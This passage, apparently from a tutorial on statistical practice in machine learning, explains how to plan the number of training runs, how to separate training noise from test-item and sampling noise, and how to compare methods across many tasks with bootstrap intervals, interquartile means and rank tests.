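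Ten pairs of CIFAR-10 runs were enough to certify the two optimisers as equivalent, but a smaller study would almost certainly have failed. Knopov and Shvai tried every possible selection from the ten pairs. They could certify equivalence in 4% of the selections of two pairs, 3% of those of three and 7% of those of five.

### Planning from a pilot

All these counts depend on an estimate of σ. In Knopov and Shvai's first example, the estimate came from two runs of each method, and the two methods appeared to have very different spreads. The resulting 95% interval for the number of runs is 4 to 3,542. Assuming that both methods vary equally narrows it to between 4 and about 430. That is still too wide to plan from, so the figure of 12 gives only the order of magnitude.

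One recommendation is a pilot of four to six runs per method. With five pilot runs per method, the 95% interval for the required number of runs extends from about half the estimate to 3.7 times it. If the estimate is 12 runs, the interval is about 6 to 44.

To see how often such a plan succeeds, they simulated the whole procedure with the 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks. Each time, they drew five pilot runs per method, calculated the number of runs needed for 80% power and tested that many new runs. The methods were equivalent by construction, but the test certified equivalence in only 66% of the simulations with the wider margin and 60% with the narrower one. About two-thirds of the pilots led to too few runs. Ten pilot runs have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds, so most pilots missed the tail that makes σ large. When they simulated bell-shaped scores instead, the rates rose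 to 72% and 69%, still below 80%.

Their remedy is to plan with a cautious value of σ. The researcher replaces the pilot variance with its upper 80% confidence bound, which the true variance should exceed only 20% of the time. With five pilot runs of each method, this multiplies the variance by about 1.74, and the required number of runs rises in nearly the same proportion.

| Plan | Success, margin 1.73 points | Average total runs | Success, margin 1 point | Average total runs |
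|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot variance as measured | 66% | 34 | 60% | 77 |
| Upper 80% bound on the pilot variance | 80% | 50 | 78% | 121 |
| True variance known, no pilot | 79% | 24 | 80% | 66 |

The totals cover both methods and include the pilot. Not knowing σ roughly doubles the number of runs needed for a reliable experiment. With bell-shaped scores, the cautious rule reached 89% and 88%, more than the researcher had asked for, so some of the extra runs would have been unnecessary.

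The same rule helps when planning to detect a difference. In the example of Colas and colleagues, an unlucky pilot led to seven runs per method when 17 were needed. Using the upper bound would have raised the number to about 11, which is still too few, but the power would have been about 64% instead of 46%.

Knopov and Shvai left the pilot runs out of the final test. Including them would save training runs, but the number of runs would depend on some of the scores being tested. The researcher would then have to check separately that the false positive rate stays at 5%.

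## Can error bars from the test set replace repeated training?

Many papers, especially on language models, train or download one model and calculate error bars from the test questions instead of from repeated runs. Common software makes this easy. For example, *lm-eval*, the evaluation program described in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), reports a bootstrapped standard error over the questions by default. Such error bars can support a claim about the trained model that was tested, but not about how another run of the same method would score.

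### What error bars over questions cover

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error then describes how much a model's score would typically change with a new sample of the same size.

In Miller's invented example, a model called Galleon scores 65.5% on 5,000 mathematics problems and a model called Dreadnought scores 63.0%. Each score has a standard error of 0.7 points. Both models answered the same problems and tend to fail on the same ones, so Miller analyses the difference between their scores on each problem. This reduces the standard error of Galleon's lead from about 1.0 to 0.7 points and gives a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points for the lead.

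Related questions need a further correction. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. When Miller treated each passage as a cluster, the standard error for one real model rose from 0.44 to 1.34. These corrections can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a program for such calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

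None of Miller's formulas has a term for retraining. If the true accuracy of both methods varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.41 points from training alone. Adding the noise from the questions gives √(0.7² + 1.41²), or about 1.6 points, and the interval for the difference between the *methods* runs from −0.6 to 5.6 points. Galleon's training method may therefore not be the better one, even though Galleon is the better model. Reimers and Gurevych's false positive rates of up to 34.5% came from confusing models with methods, because they tested single taggers on resampled sentences.

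Miller's formulas are therefore suitable for choosing between two released models or two prompts. Miller also recommends them for comparing hyperparameters. If the hyperparameters are training settings, such as the learning rate, the formulas can only show which of the two resulting models is better.

### Four kinds of noise

| Source of noise | What changes | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | The weights, because training starts again | More training runs |
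| Test item | The questions in the test set | More questions |
| Sampled answer | The same model's answer to the same question | More answers per question |
| Checkpoint | The moment in training at which the researcher saves the weights | Averaging over several saved versions |

Papers use the word "seed" for both the first and third sources. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret video, reports a standard deviation below 0.5 points across three seeds. These seeds were three evaluations of one trained model, which always chose its most likely next word. The standard deviation therefore shows that the evaluation is repeatable, but it doesn't measure variation between training runs.

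Sampled answers vary because language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution. Robots' results also vary when a test is repeated. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested trained models on a robot arm that had to put a ball in a basket. When the same model attempted the same ten placements twice, the number of successes differed by 2 on average. Two sets of ten coin tosses differ by about 1.8 heads on average, so a gap of this size between two robots would be little evidence that one is better.

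More answers to each question reduce this noise, but only up to a point. With K answers to each of n questions, Miller's formula is:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + answer variance/K)/n

Here the variance between questions is the variance in the model's chance of answering each one correctly. If these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. Averaging four answers per question halves the total variance, but no number of answers can cut it below a third of its single-answer value. Making the model always choose its most likely word does not solve this. In a true-or-false test with the same spread of chances, it would remove the answer variance but triple the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

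When two models answer the same questions, much of the variance between questions cancels, so the variance from sampling answers matters more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that the noise from sampled answers was usually larger than the remaining noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points to be significant if the researcher ignores the pairing and samples one answer per problem. With pairing and many answers per problem, a difference of 2 to 4 points is typically enough. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) recommends at least ten evaluations per model, because scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition varied greatly with only one or two evaluations.

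If a researcher evaluates each training run only once, the spread between runs also includes noise from sampling the answers. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) measured the spread and the sampling noise separately. Repeated evaluations of fixed models gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points, even with 32 answers per question. Three training runs of the paper's new method varied by 0.3 points, which sampling noise alone could explain.

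Checkpoint noise takes the least compute to measure, because one training run provides many saved versions of the model. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter language model ten times with new initial weights and ten times with new data orders. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy spanned 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints. Benchmarks with noisier checkpoints tended to have a larger spread between runs. Checkpoint noise explained 82% of the variation across benchmarks in noise from initial weights, and 86% of the variation in noise from data order.

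Because of this correlation, researchers can use checkpoints to identify noisy benchmarks, but the two spreads may differ in size. The last checkpoints of a run share their initial weights and most of their training, so a lucky start can raise all their scores without widening the spread between them.

### The two-level model

Knopov and Shvai combine training noise and test noise in a *two-level model*. Each trained model has a true score, which it would get on unlimited test data. The true score varies from run to run, and the measured score differs from it because the test set is finite:

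measured score = method's mean + effect of the run + test error

If each run gets its own randomly drawn test set, the two kinds of variance add up:

variance of a score = σ² + v

σ² is the run-to-run variance of the true scores and v is the item-level variance. With n runs of each method and equal variances, the difference between the two methods' mean scores has a variance of 2(σ² + v)/n. More runs reduce the contribution of both terms, while a larger test set reduces only v.

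Suppose a method averages 90%, its true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each test set has 1,000 questions. Then σ² is 1 and v is about 0.9, so a single score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Testing the same model on 100,000 questions would reduce v to 0.009, but the score's standard deviation would still be 1.0. Averaging ten runs, each tested on 1,000 new questions, would reduce the standard deviation to 0.44 while using a tenth as many test questions.

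With separate test sets, researchers do not need to estimate v because the spread between the measured scores already includes it. An ordinary Welch's test therefore accounts for both sources of variation.

### When all runs share one test set

Researchers nearly always score all runs on the same test set. If that set is unusually hard, every score drops, but the spread between runs doesn't reflect this. Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks had 94.42% accuracy on 10,000 test images, for which the usual formula gives a standard error over images of 0.23 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was only about 0.15 points, because most images were easy for every run or hard for every run.

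Welch's test on such scores addresses the narrower question of which method does better on *this test set*, averaged over training runs. Knopov and Shvai consider this the usual question in benchmark comparisons, and the test is valid for it.

A claim about all data of the same kind needs more than repeated training, because the test set may happen to contain many questions that suit method A. A's lead would then be too large in every run, and neither more runs nor the spread between them would reveal the error. If the test set is equally hard for both methods, its difficulty cancels when the researcher subtracts one mean from the other. In Wang's example, model A answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 52, with no randomness in the answers. Repeating the test would give B a lead of exactly 2 questions every time, but a new set of questions could easily reverse it.

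Resampling the test questions can estimate the error from using a limited number of them, if they are a random sample from the population of interest. Checking whether the benchmark represents the intended use requires results from other benchmarks, which resampling cannot replace.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

To check how often 95% intervals contain the true value, Knopov and Shvai simulated two equally good methods, scored by AUROC on a shared test set of 2,000 familiar and 2,000 unfamiliar items. They calculated one bootstrap interval by resampling only the items and another by resampling both the runs and the items. The table shows how often each interval contained the true difference of zero when the standard deviation between runs was 0.01, the largest value they tried. Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated experiments.

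| What the bootstrap resamples | 2 runs per method | 5 to 8 runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| Items only | About 53% | About 53% |
| Runs and items | 84% | 94% to 95% |

For a bell curve, 53% coverage means the interval extends about 0.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The intervals from items alone were therefore little more than a third as wide as they should have been. More runs did not help, because the intervals shrank along with the true error.

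Resampling runs also fails when there are only two per method. If item noise is negligible, the interval then extends from the lowest to the highest of the four differences found by subtracting one of B's scores from one of A's. It excludes zero whenever both runs of one method score higher than both runs of the other. For two identical methods, that happens in two of the six possible orders of the four scores, so the interval contains the true difference of zero only two thirds of the time. The simulated coverage was higher, at 84%, because item noise widened the intervals. When item difficulty was more consistent across runs, the intervals widened less, and coverage fell to 73% with two runs and 90% with five.

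The opposite error occurs when training noise is small. With a standard deviation between runs of 0.002, the intervals from resampling both runs and items were too wide, containing the true value 98% to 100% of the time. Part of the noise in each score is specific to one run on one item. Resampling counts this part about three times, once through the runs, once through the items, and once through their combination.

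### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues had already proposed resampling both test examples and training runs for their 25 retrained copies of BERT, a procedure they call the *Multi-Bootstrap*. It starts from a table with one row for each test example and one column for each training run. For accuracy, each cell records whether that run got that example right.

1. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement.
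2. Draw as many columns as the table has, also with replacement.
3. Score each drawn run on the drawn examples and average the scores.
4. Repeat the first three steps, for example 1,000 times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty from runs and examples together.

Suppose that on a four-question test, run 1 answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly, run 2 answers questions 1 and 2 correctly, and run 3 answers only question 1 correctly. Their average score is 50%. If one round of resampling draws runs 1, 3 and 3 and questions 1, 1, 3 and 4, the scores are 75%, 50% and 50%, and the average for that round is 58%.

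To compare two methods, the researcher subtracts one method's average from the other's in each round. Both methods get the same drawn examples. If each run of the new method began from a baseline run, the program also draws the runs in matching pairs. Otherwise, it draws runs separately for each method. The one-sided p-value is the share of rounds in which the new method does not beat the baseline. If the baseline has only one run, the procedure can show where that run's score falls among the new method's scores, but it cannot estimate how much the baseline varies across runs.

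Sellam and colleagues applied the procedure to gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how closely a system's bias across 60 occupations followed the real proportions of men and women in those jobs. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, so a single copy of BERT could have shown either a weak or a strong correlation. Further training on text with the gendered pronouns swapped reduced the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26. With the runs paired, the p-value was 0.001.

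They then asked whether using swapped text from the start of pretraining would reduce the bias further. In 25 new models the average correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the models that had seen swapped text only at the end. The evidence for this improvement depended on what they resampled:

| What the bootstrap resamples | p-value | What the p-value is about |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 | The two methods, on these 60 occupations |
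| Examples only | 0.053 | These 50 trained models, on occupations in general |
| Seeds and examples | 0.132 | The two methods, on occupations in general |

Someone who resampled only the seeds would have reported a clear improvement, but the evidence for a general improvement is weak. The p-value from resampling both the seeds and the test examples may be somewhat too high, because this method counts part of the noise more than once.

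### Which source is larger?

Two recent papers seem to disagree about which error bar matters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that training variance was "roughly twice as large" as the sampling error from the test questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* calls item sampling the dominant source of uncertainty and recommends comparing models using intervals over items.

The claim of "roughly twice" seems to come from comparing the 7.7-point range of three training runs with a margin of ±3.4 points for 1,000 questions, but a range and a margin are different kinds of quantity. If 3.4 points is a 95% margin, as its size suggests, the standard error from the questions is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points, about 2.5 times as large, which makes the variance more than six times as large. Because that standard deviation is estimated from only three runs, the true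 ratio of the standard deviations could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 16. Training noise was probably the larger source of variation in this experiment, but how much larger is unclear.

The error bars in both papers fit their purpose. The Greek study needed repeated training because it compared training recipes, while *VANTAGE-Bench* needs intervals over test items because it compares finished models. The three repeated evaluations in *VANTAGE-Bench* involved no retraining, so they cannot show that item noise exceeds training noise.

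*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) reports both kinds of uncertainty for models that look for reused sentences in the Latin text *De Trinitate*. The new model ranked the correct match first for 58% to 63% of sentences (95% interval over sentences), and no other model's interval extended above 51%. Its 13-point lead was also large compared with the spread over three training seeds. The results for *detecting* reused sentences were less clear. The new model and another one, LaBerta-TSDAE, differed by 0.03 in AUROC, and the new model's standard deviation between seeds was 0.013. If both methods vary that much, two single runs of equally good methods would differ by more than 0.036 in 5% of comparisons, so this gap could be due to luck in training.

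### Choosing between more seeds, more items and more evaluations

A *crossed random-effects* analysis estimates each source of variance separately. "Crossed" means that every run faces every test item, and "random effects" means that the analysis treats both the runs and the items as samples from larger populations. Reveron-Fonseca applied this method to the grid-world agents with and without a memory, using 30 training seeds for each. Every trained agent played 64 test maps three more times with its weights fixed. The model for one result is:

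result = mean + seed effect + map effect + seed-by-map effect + evaluation noise

The seed-by-map effect arises when a particular trained agent is unusually good or bad on a particular map. Replaying the same agent on the same map separates this effect from evaluation noise. With S seeds, M maps and R evaluations, the variance of an agent's mean score is:

seed/S + seed-by-map/(S × M) + noise/(S × M × R) + map/M

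Each name stands for the variance from that source. The last term matters only for claims about new maps, because all runs share the same test maps.

For the agent without a memory, the variances were 0.0032 for seeds, 0.0184 for seed-by-map effects and 0.1313 for evaluation noise. One run, evaluated once on 64 maps, therefore has a variance of:

0.0032 + 0.0184/64 + 0.1313/64 = 0.0055

Evaluation noise accounted for 0.0021 of this, or 37%. Its share was 16% for the agent with a memory and 25% for the difference between the two agents. Most of the variation in final success therefore came from real differences between trained agents. Evaluating each agent three times instead of once would reduce the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36.

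Extra evaluations were far more useful for the noisy verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved agents, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents with a memory. Evaluating each agent three times instead of once would cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap from 369 to 183.

The number of maps was the main limit on the precision of claims about new maps. The map variance for the agent without a memory was 0.0911, which gives a standard error of 3.8 points over 64 maps. The 95% margin is therefore at least 7.4 points, even with unlimited training seeds. Differences between the agents were easier to measure, because some maps are hard for both. Still, estimating the difference to within 5 points took 21 pairs of runs for the 64 test maps and 178 for maps in general.

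## How are results over many tasks compared?

Researchers often test a learning method on a suite of tasks, such as 26 video games or 14 data sets, and train it several times on each one. The scores form a table with a row for each task and a column for each run. The rows are hard to combine because tasks use different scales. A good score might be 20 in one game and 20,000 in another, and an average of the two would depend almost entirely on the second. A method can also be better on some tasks and worse on others, so a method that does better on the suite overall may not do better on tasks outside it.

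### One hundred runs of five algorithms

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues tested how far readers could trust published results on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games. A reinforcement learning algorithm gets only 100,000 steps in each game, or two to three hours of play. In most papers, researchers had trained each algorithm three or five times per game. They usually averaged the runs in each game and reported the median of the 26 averages.

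Agarwal and colleagues chose five influential algorithms, DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR, and trained each 100 times on every game. Including a variant of DrQ and some extra runs of DER, this came to 18,200 training runs and at least 2,400 days of computing on graphics processors. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 and calculated each set's median to see what other teams might have reported from the same experiment.

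The medians varied widely from set to set, and some published medians were far from the average of the redrawn ones. OTR beat DER in the published figures, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. With five runs per game, the 95% interval for SPR's lead over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance.

The median was also biased: with few runs, it was too high or too low on average. Suppose an algorithm's true average scores in three games are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. If the measured average in each of the last two games is independently either 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, the median is the lower of those two values. It is 0.4 three quarters of the time and 0.6 otherwise, so it averages 0.45 instead of 0.5. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a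 third of SPR's lead over the DrQ variant. The size and direction of the bias varied between algorithms, so it did not cancel in comparisons.

Agarwal and colleagues found that medians needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. They also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. They needed 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement in the median and 100 to detect a 10% improvement.

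Some published gains came from the evaluation procedure. The reported scores for an algorithm called SUNRISE came from the best of eight hyperparameter configurations, chosen separately for each game. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same procedure to DER, using a hyperparameter that had no effect, and reproduced much of SUNRISE's improvement.

### Putting the games on one scale

To combine games, researchers first *normalise* the scores:

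normalised score = (score − random player's score) / (human score − random player's score)

If random play earns 200 points in a game and a human earns 4,200, an algorithm that earns 1,800 has a normalised score of 1,600/4,000, or 0.4.

The next table shows normalised scores for two invented algorithms, V and W, with three runs in each of four games.

| Game | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
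| 2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.0, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 4 | 4.0, 5.0, 6.0 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 |

V's mean is much higher than W's, but only because of game 4. Agarwal and colleagues found a more extreme case on the full Atari benchmark, where two algorithms had normalised scores above 50 in the game *James Bond*. A score of 50 in one game adds about 0.9 to an average over 55 games. The median avoids this problem but is unaffected by most of the table's values, since an algorithm could score zero in nearly half the games without changing its median.

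Agarwal and colleagues recommend three other summaries for M games with N runs each.

The *interquartile mean* (IQM) is the average of the middle half of all M × N scores. V has 12 scores, so the researcher removes the lowest three and the highest three and averages the other six:

(0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1)/6 = 0.70

The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall from a target score γ, usually 1:

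optimality gap = sum over all runs of max(γ − score, 0) / (M × N)

Runs above the target have a shortfall of zero, so V's three runs in game 4 add nothing. V's other shortfalls add up to 4.6, so its gap is 4.6/12, or 0.38.

The *average probability of improvement* is P(V>W) calculated within each game and then averaged over the games. Each game has nine pairings. V wins none in games 1 and 2, eight in game 3 (counting two ties as half a win each) and all nine in game 4. The average is (0 + 0 + 0.89 + 1)/4, or 0.47.

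| Summary | V | W | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.63 | 1.05 | V |
| Median of the game averages | 0.70 | 0.65 | V |
| Interquartile mean | 0.70 | 0.73 | W |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.33 | W |
| Average probability of improvement | 0.47 | 0.53 | W |

A *performance profile* shows why the summaries disagree. For each threshold τ, it gives the share of runs that score above it:

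profile(τ) = number of runs with a score above τ / (M × N)

| Threshold | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 33% | 25% |
| 3.5 | 25% | 0% |

Algorithm W has fewer very poor runs, but algorithm V has more excellent ones, so their curves cross. If one algorithm's curve were higher everywhere, its scores would be stochastically larger, but this rarely happens on suites with many tasks.

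### Intervals from a stratified bootstrap

All these summaries need error bars. Agarwal and colleagues use a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples the runs of each game separately:

1. In each game, draw as many runs as it has, with replacement.
2. Recalculate the summary from the drawn scores of all the games.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results.

If V's draws are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 in game 2 and 0.9, 0.9 and 1.1 in game 3, its IQM for that round is 0.67. Over all possible draws, the 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.77.

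With few runs per game, resampling underestimates the standard error, as it did for the ten scores of methods A and B, and adding more games does not fix this. By the same arithmetic, a nominal 95% interval for a mean over many games contains the true value only about 89% of the time with three runs per game, 92% with five and 94% with ten. In tests with 200 runs of DER, Agarwal and colleagues also found that intervals were good with about ten or more runs per game, and they suggest using a higher nominal level when there are only three. Intervals for a single game needed 20 to 30 runs because they cannot use scores from the other games.

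The IQM also takes fewer runs to estimate than the median. When the number of runs increased from three to 100, SPR's expected median changed by 0.05, while its expected IQM changed by only 0.006.

### What the summaries hide

These tools are still common. For example, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) compares three algorithms on Atari 100k using interquartile means (0.84, 0.72 and 0.96), 95% intervals and performance profiles.

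The main criticism of the IQM is that it often removes whole tasks instead of odd runs. Algorithm V's three lowest scores are all from game 1 and its three highest are all from game 4, so its IQM depends only on games 2 and 3. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection about Atari 100k. They split the 26 games in half by how well four earlier agents had done compared with humans. The agent with the best overall mean, 1.46, scored 21 times higher on the easier half than on the harder half, where it was the worst of the agents compared. None of the usual summaries showed this. In a performance profile, the very high scores stretch the axis so far that differences among low scores are hard to see.

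Lim and colleagues propose the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of the average scores a and b on the two halves. An agent with averages of 0.1 and 11 gets 0.20, and one with 0.2 and 10 gets 0.39, although the first has the higher ordinary mean. This measure rewards progress on hard games, but the ranking depends on a split derived from four particular agents. Lim and colleagues also introduced a new agent that ranks first on their measure. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier suggested a simpler check that needs no split, the mean of the lowest quarter of runs, which is 0.10 for V and 0.23 for W.

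Trimming can hide unreliability too. In *SUN* (2026), a paper on agents that explore mazes, one version of the new method ranked second by the IQM but fifth by the median of its maze-coverage score. It collapsed with some seeds on the two hardest mazes, and the IQM left out those runs. *SUN* defends the IQM as a measure of typical performance, which is reasonable if the paper also reports the collapses.

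Normalisation is also a choice, and it can determine which algorithm ranks best. Suppose random play scores 0 in each of two games, one algorithm scores 20 and 350, and another scores 40 and 250.

| Reference scores for the two games | First algorithm's mean | Second algorithm's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Human player: 10 and 250 | (2.0 + 1.4)/2 = 1.70 | (4.0 + 1.0)/2 = 2.50 |
| Highest possible: 200 and 500 | (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.40 | (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35 |

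A game with a low reference score counts heavily in the mean. On Procgen, the set of 16 video games, papers usually divided each score by the score of an older algorithm, PPO, so a few games dominated the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the estimated lowest and highest possible scores instead. The probability of improvement does not depend on the reference scores, because it compares runs only within a game.

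### How likely were the claimed improvements?

Agarwal and colleagues used these tools to re-examine published comparisons. On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those their developers claimed to have beaten. On Procgen, with ten runs per game, several claimed improvements were only 50% to 70% likely.

These percentages give the chance that a run of the new algorithm beats a run of the old one in a randomly chosen game, which is different from the probability that the new algorithm is better. The figure would be 60% if the new algorithm led by about 0.36 standard deviations in every game, but also if it always won in 60% of the games and always lost in the rest. In the first case the improvement is small but consistent, while in the second the better choice depends on the game. Telling the two cases apart requires the results for each game.

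### Data sets as observations

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) describes an older approach that needs no common scale and treats each data set as one observation. The researcher reduces all the runs on a data set to one reliable score per method, then tests whether one method tends to do better across the data sets.

Demšar advises against averaging accuracy over unrelated data sets, because a point of accuracy may mean very different things on each one, and one total failure can outweigh many fair results. A paired t-test over data sets has the same weaknesses, so Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods.

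The worked example uses C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. On 14 data sets, Demšar compared its default version with one that tunes *m*, the smallest number of examples allowed in a leaf. Tuning gave a higher AUROC on ten data sets and a lower one on two, with two ties. The ranks of the differences add up to 93 in favour of tuning and 12 against, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.

The sign test, which counts only wins, is weaker. With the ties split evenly, tuning wins on 11 of the 14 data sets. Demšar calls this result significant at the 5% level, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. The paper's critical values for this test are labelled two-tailed but are those of a one-tailed test.

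Some researchers count only the data sets on which a difference is significant, which can miss a consistent difference between methods. In Demšar's hypothetical example, method A beats method B on each of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly. Chance is very unlikely to explain all 1,000 wins, even though it could explain any one of them.

For more than two methods, Demšar recommends the *Friedman test*. The researcher ranks the k methods on each of N data sets, with 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks. If all methods were equally good, every average rank R would be close to (k + 1)/2. The test measures how far they depart from that:

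χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [sum of R² − k(k + 1)²/4]

Demšar compared four versions of C4.5. They tuned nothing, *m*, a pruning setting called *cf*, or both.

| Version | Average rank over 14 data sets |
|---|---|
| Default | 3.143 |
| Tuned *m* | 2.000 |
| Tuned *cf* | 2.893 |
| Tuned both | 1.964 |

Here χ² is 9.28. A more accurate form of the test converts this to an F statistic of 3.69, which exceeds the critical value of 2.85. At least one of the versions compared therefore seems to differ from the others, and a follow-up test is needed to find out which.

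The *Nemenyi test* compares every pair of methods. Two average ranks differ significantly if the gap is at least q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)), where k is the number of methods, N is the number of tasks, and q depends on k. For four methods q is 2.569, so the gap must be at least 1.25. The largest gap in the table is 1.18, so no pair differs significantly.

A researcher who had planned to compare each tuned version only with the default would make three comparisons instead of six. The p-values for these comparisons are 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607, and after Holm's correction both versions with a tuned *m* are significantly better than the default. The researcher has to choose the comparisons, like the test, before seeing the results. García and Herrera (2008) later described more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs.

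These tests do not directly use the spread between runs. Random variation between runs still makes the measured differences between methods vary more across data sets, so using too few runs per data set mainly reduces the tests' power. The Friedman test also ignores the size of a difference, so a gain of 0.001 counts as much as a gain of 0.1 if both change the rank by one.

### Runs or tasks?

When Agarwal and colleagues resample runs and keep the games fixed, their intervals show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training on the same games. Demšar treats the data sets as a sample, so his tests are about results on other data sets of the same kind. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions from the same table of results.

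Suppose a new method's true lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 2 points, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher runs the new method and a baseline 20 times each on five tasks. For claims about tasks in general, the variance of the average lead is:

variance between tasks/M + 2 × variance between runs/(M × N) = 4/5 + 2/100 = 0.82

If the claim is only about these five tasks, the first term drops out. A third option, pooling all the runs as 100 independent pairs, is common but wrong.

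| What the researcher treats as the sample | Standard error of the average lead | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, with the tasks fixed | 0.14 | The lead on these five tasks |
| Tasks | 0.91 | The lead on tasks of this kind |
| 100 pooled pairs of runs | About 0.23 | Neither |

The pooled figure is too large for the five tasks, because it counts the fixed differences between them as uncertainty, and far too small for tasks in general. If the two methods were equally good over all tasks of this kind, the pooled analysis would still show a difference about 60% of the time. With five tasks, more runs cannot bring the standard error for tasks in general below √(4/5), or 0.89. Training each method once on each of 100 tasks would instead have given a standard error of 0.24.

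*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* calls this mistake *pseudoreplication*, or counting observations that depend on one another as if they were independent. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) deliberately includes an example, a test on 90 pairs of scores from combinations of data set, training regime, seed and model selection rule. Some of these pairs are not independent because they come from applying different selection rules to the same training run. The difference is significant if all 90 pairs are counted as independent, but not in the analysis that counts them properly. The paper estimates that using 90 as the sample size overstates it about tenfold.

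Researchers can also resample both tasks and runs. When Agarwal and colleagues did this for 55 Atari games, the intervals became much wider. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to AI agents that operate phone apps. Its benchmark has 15 apps, each with several task templates, and the agent attempts each template several times with different data and screen layouts. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time when the bootstrap resampled only the repeated attempts. Coverage rose to 56% when the bootstrap also resampled the data and layouts, and to 95% when it resampled the templates as well. D'Oro and colleagues keep the 15 apps fixed because people selected them by hand, so the intervals do not apply to other apps. The intervals also exclude variation from retraining, because the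 agents were already trained.

Nobody draws benchmark tasks at random, so treating them as a sample creates a problem that no formula solves. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, measured how much the choice of tasks matters. They used 114 data sets to train ten algorithms that learn to control robots or play games from recorded behaviour. They then drew thousands of smaller benchmarks at random from the 57 data sets on continuous control, which mostly involve simulated robots.

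| Data sets in the smaller benchmark | How often the winner differed from that of the full suite |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

A winner counted as different only if it came first by both the IQM and the optimality gap. Two separately assembled benchmarks would probably have different winners more often than this, because each smaller benchmark was drawn entirely from the full suite. Omi and colleagues also searched the random draws and found, for each of three algorithms, benchmarks of 10 to 12 data sets on which it came first by a clear margin. Earlier papers had used suites of about that size.

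The data sets also fall into families, so 57 data sets provide less evidence than 57 independent ones would. Omi and colleagues grouped them by who or what had produced the recorded behaviour, such as humans, scripted controllers or other learning algorithms. They then compared the algorithms' rankings between groups using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. The correlation averaged about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. The algorithm that led the full suite also led on the human data, but a different one led on the scripted data and another on data from reinforcement learning. A researcher recommending a method for human demonstrations therefore learns more from the seven data sets of that kind than from the average over all 57.

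## What can be done when training is too expensive to repeat?

Repeating a run is easy when training takes minutes, but a team that trains a large language model often does so only once. A second run costs as much as the first and usually produces a model of about the same quality. For the same money, the team could train a larger model, train the same one for longer, or test another idea. Verma says that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds, roughly the number needed to detect a typical published gain of 2 points.

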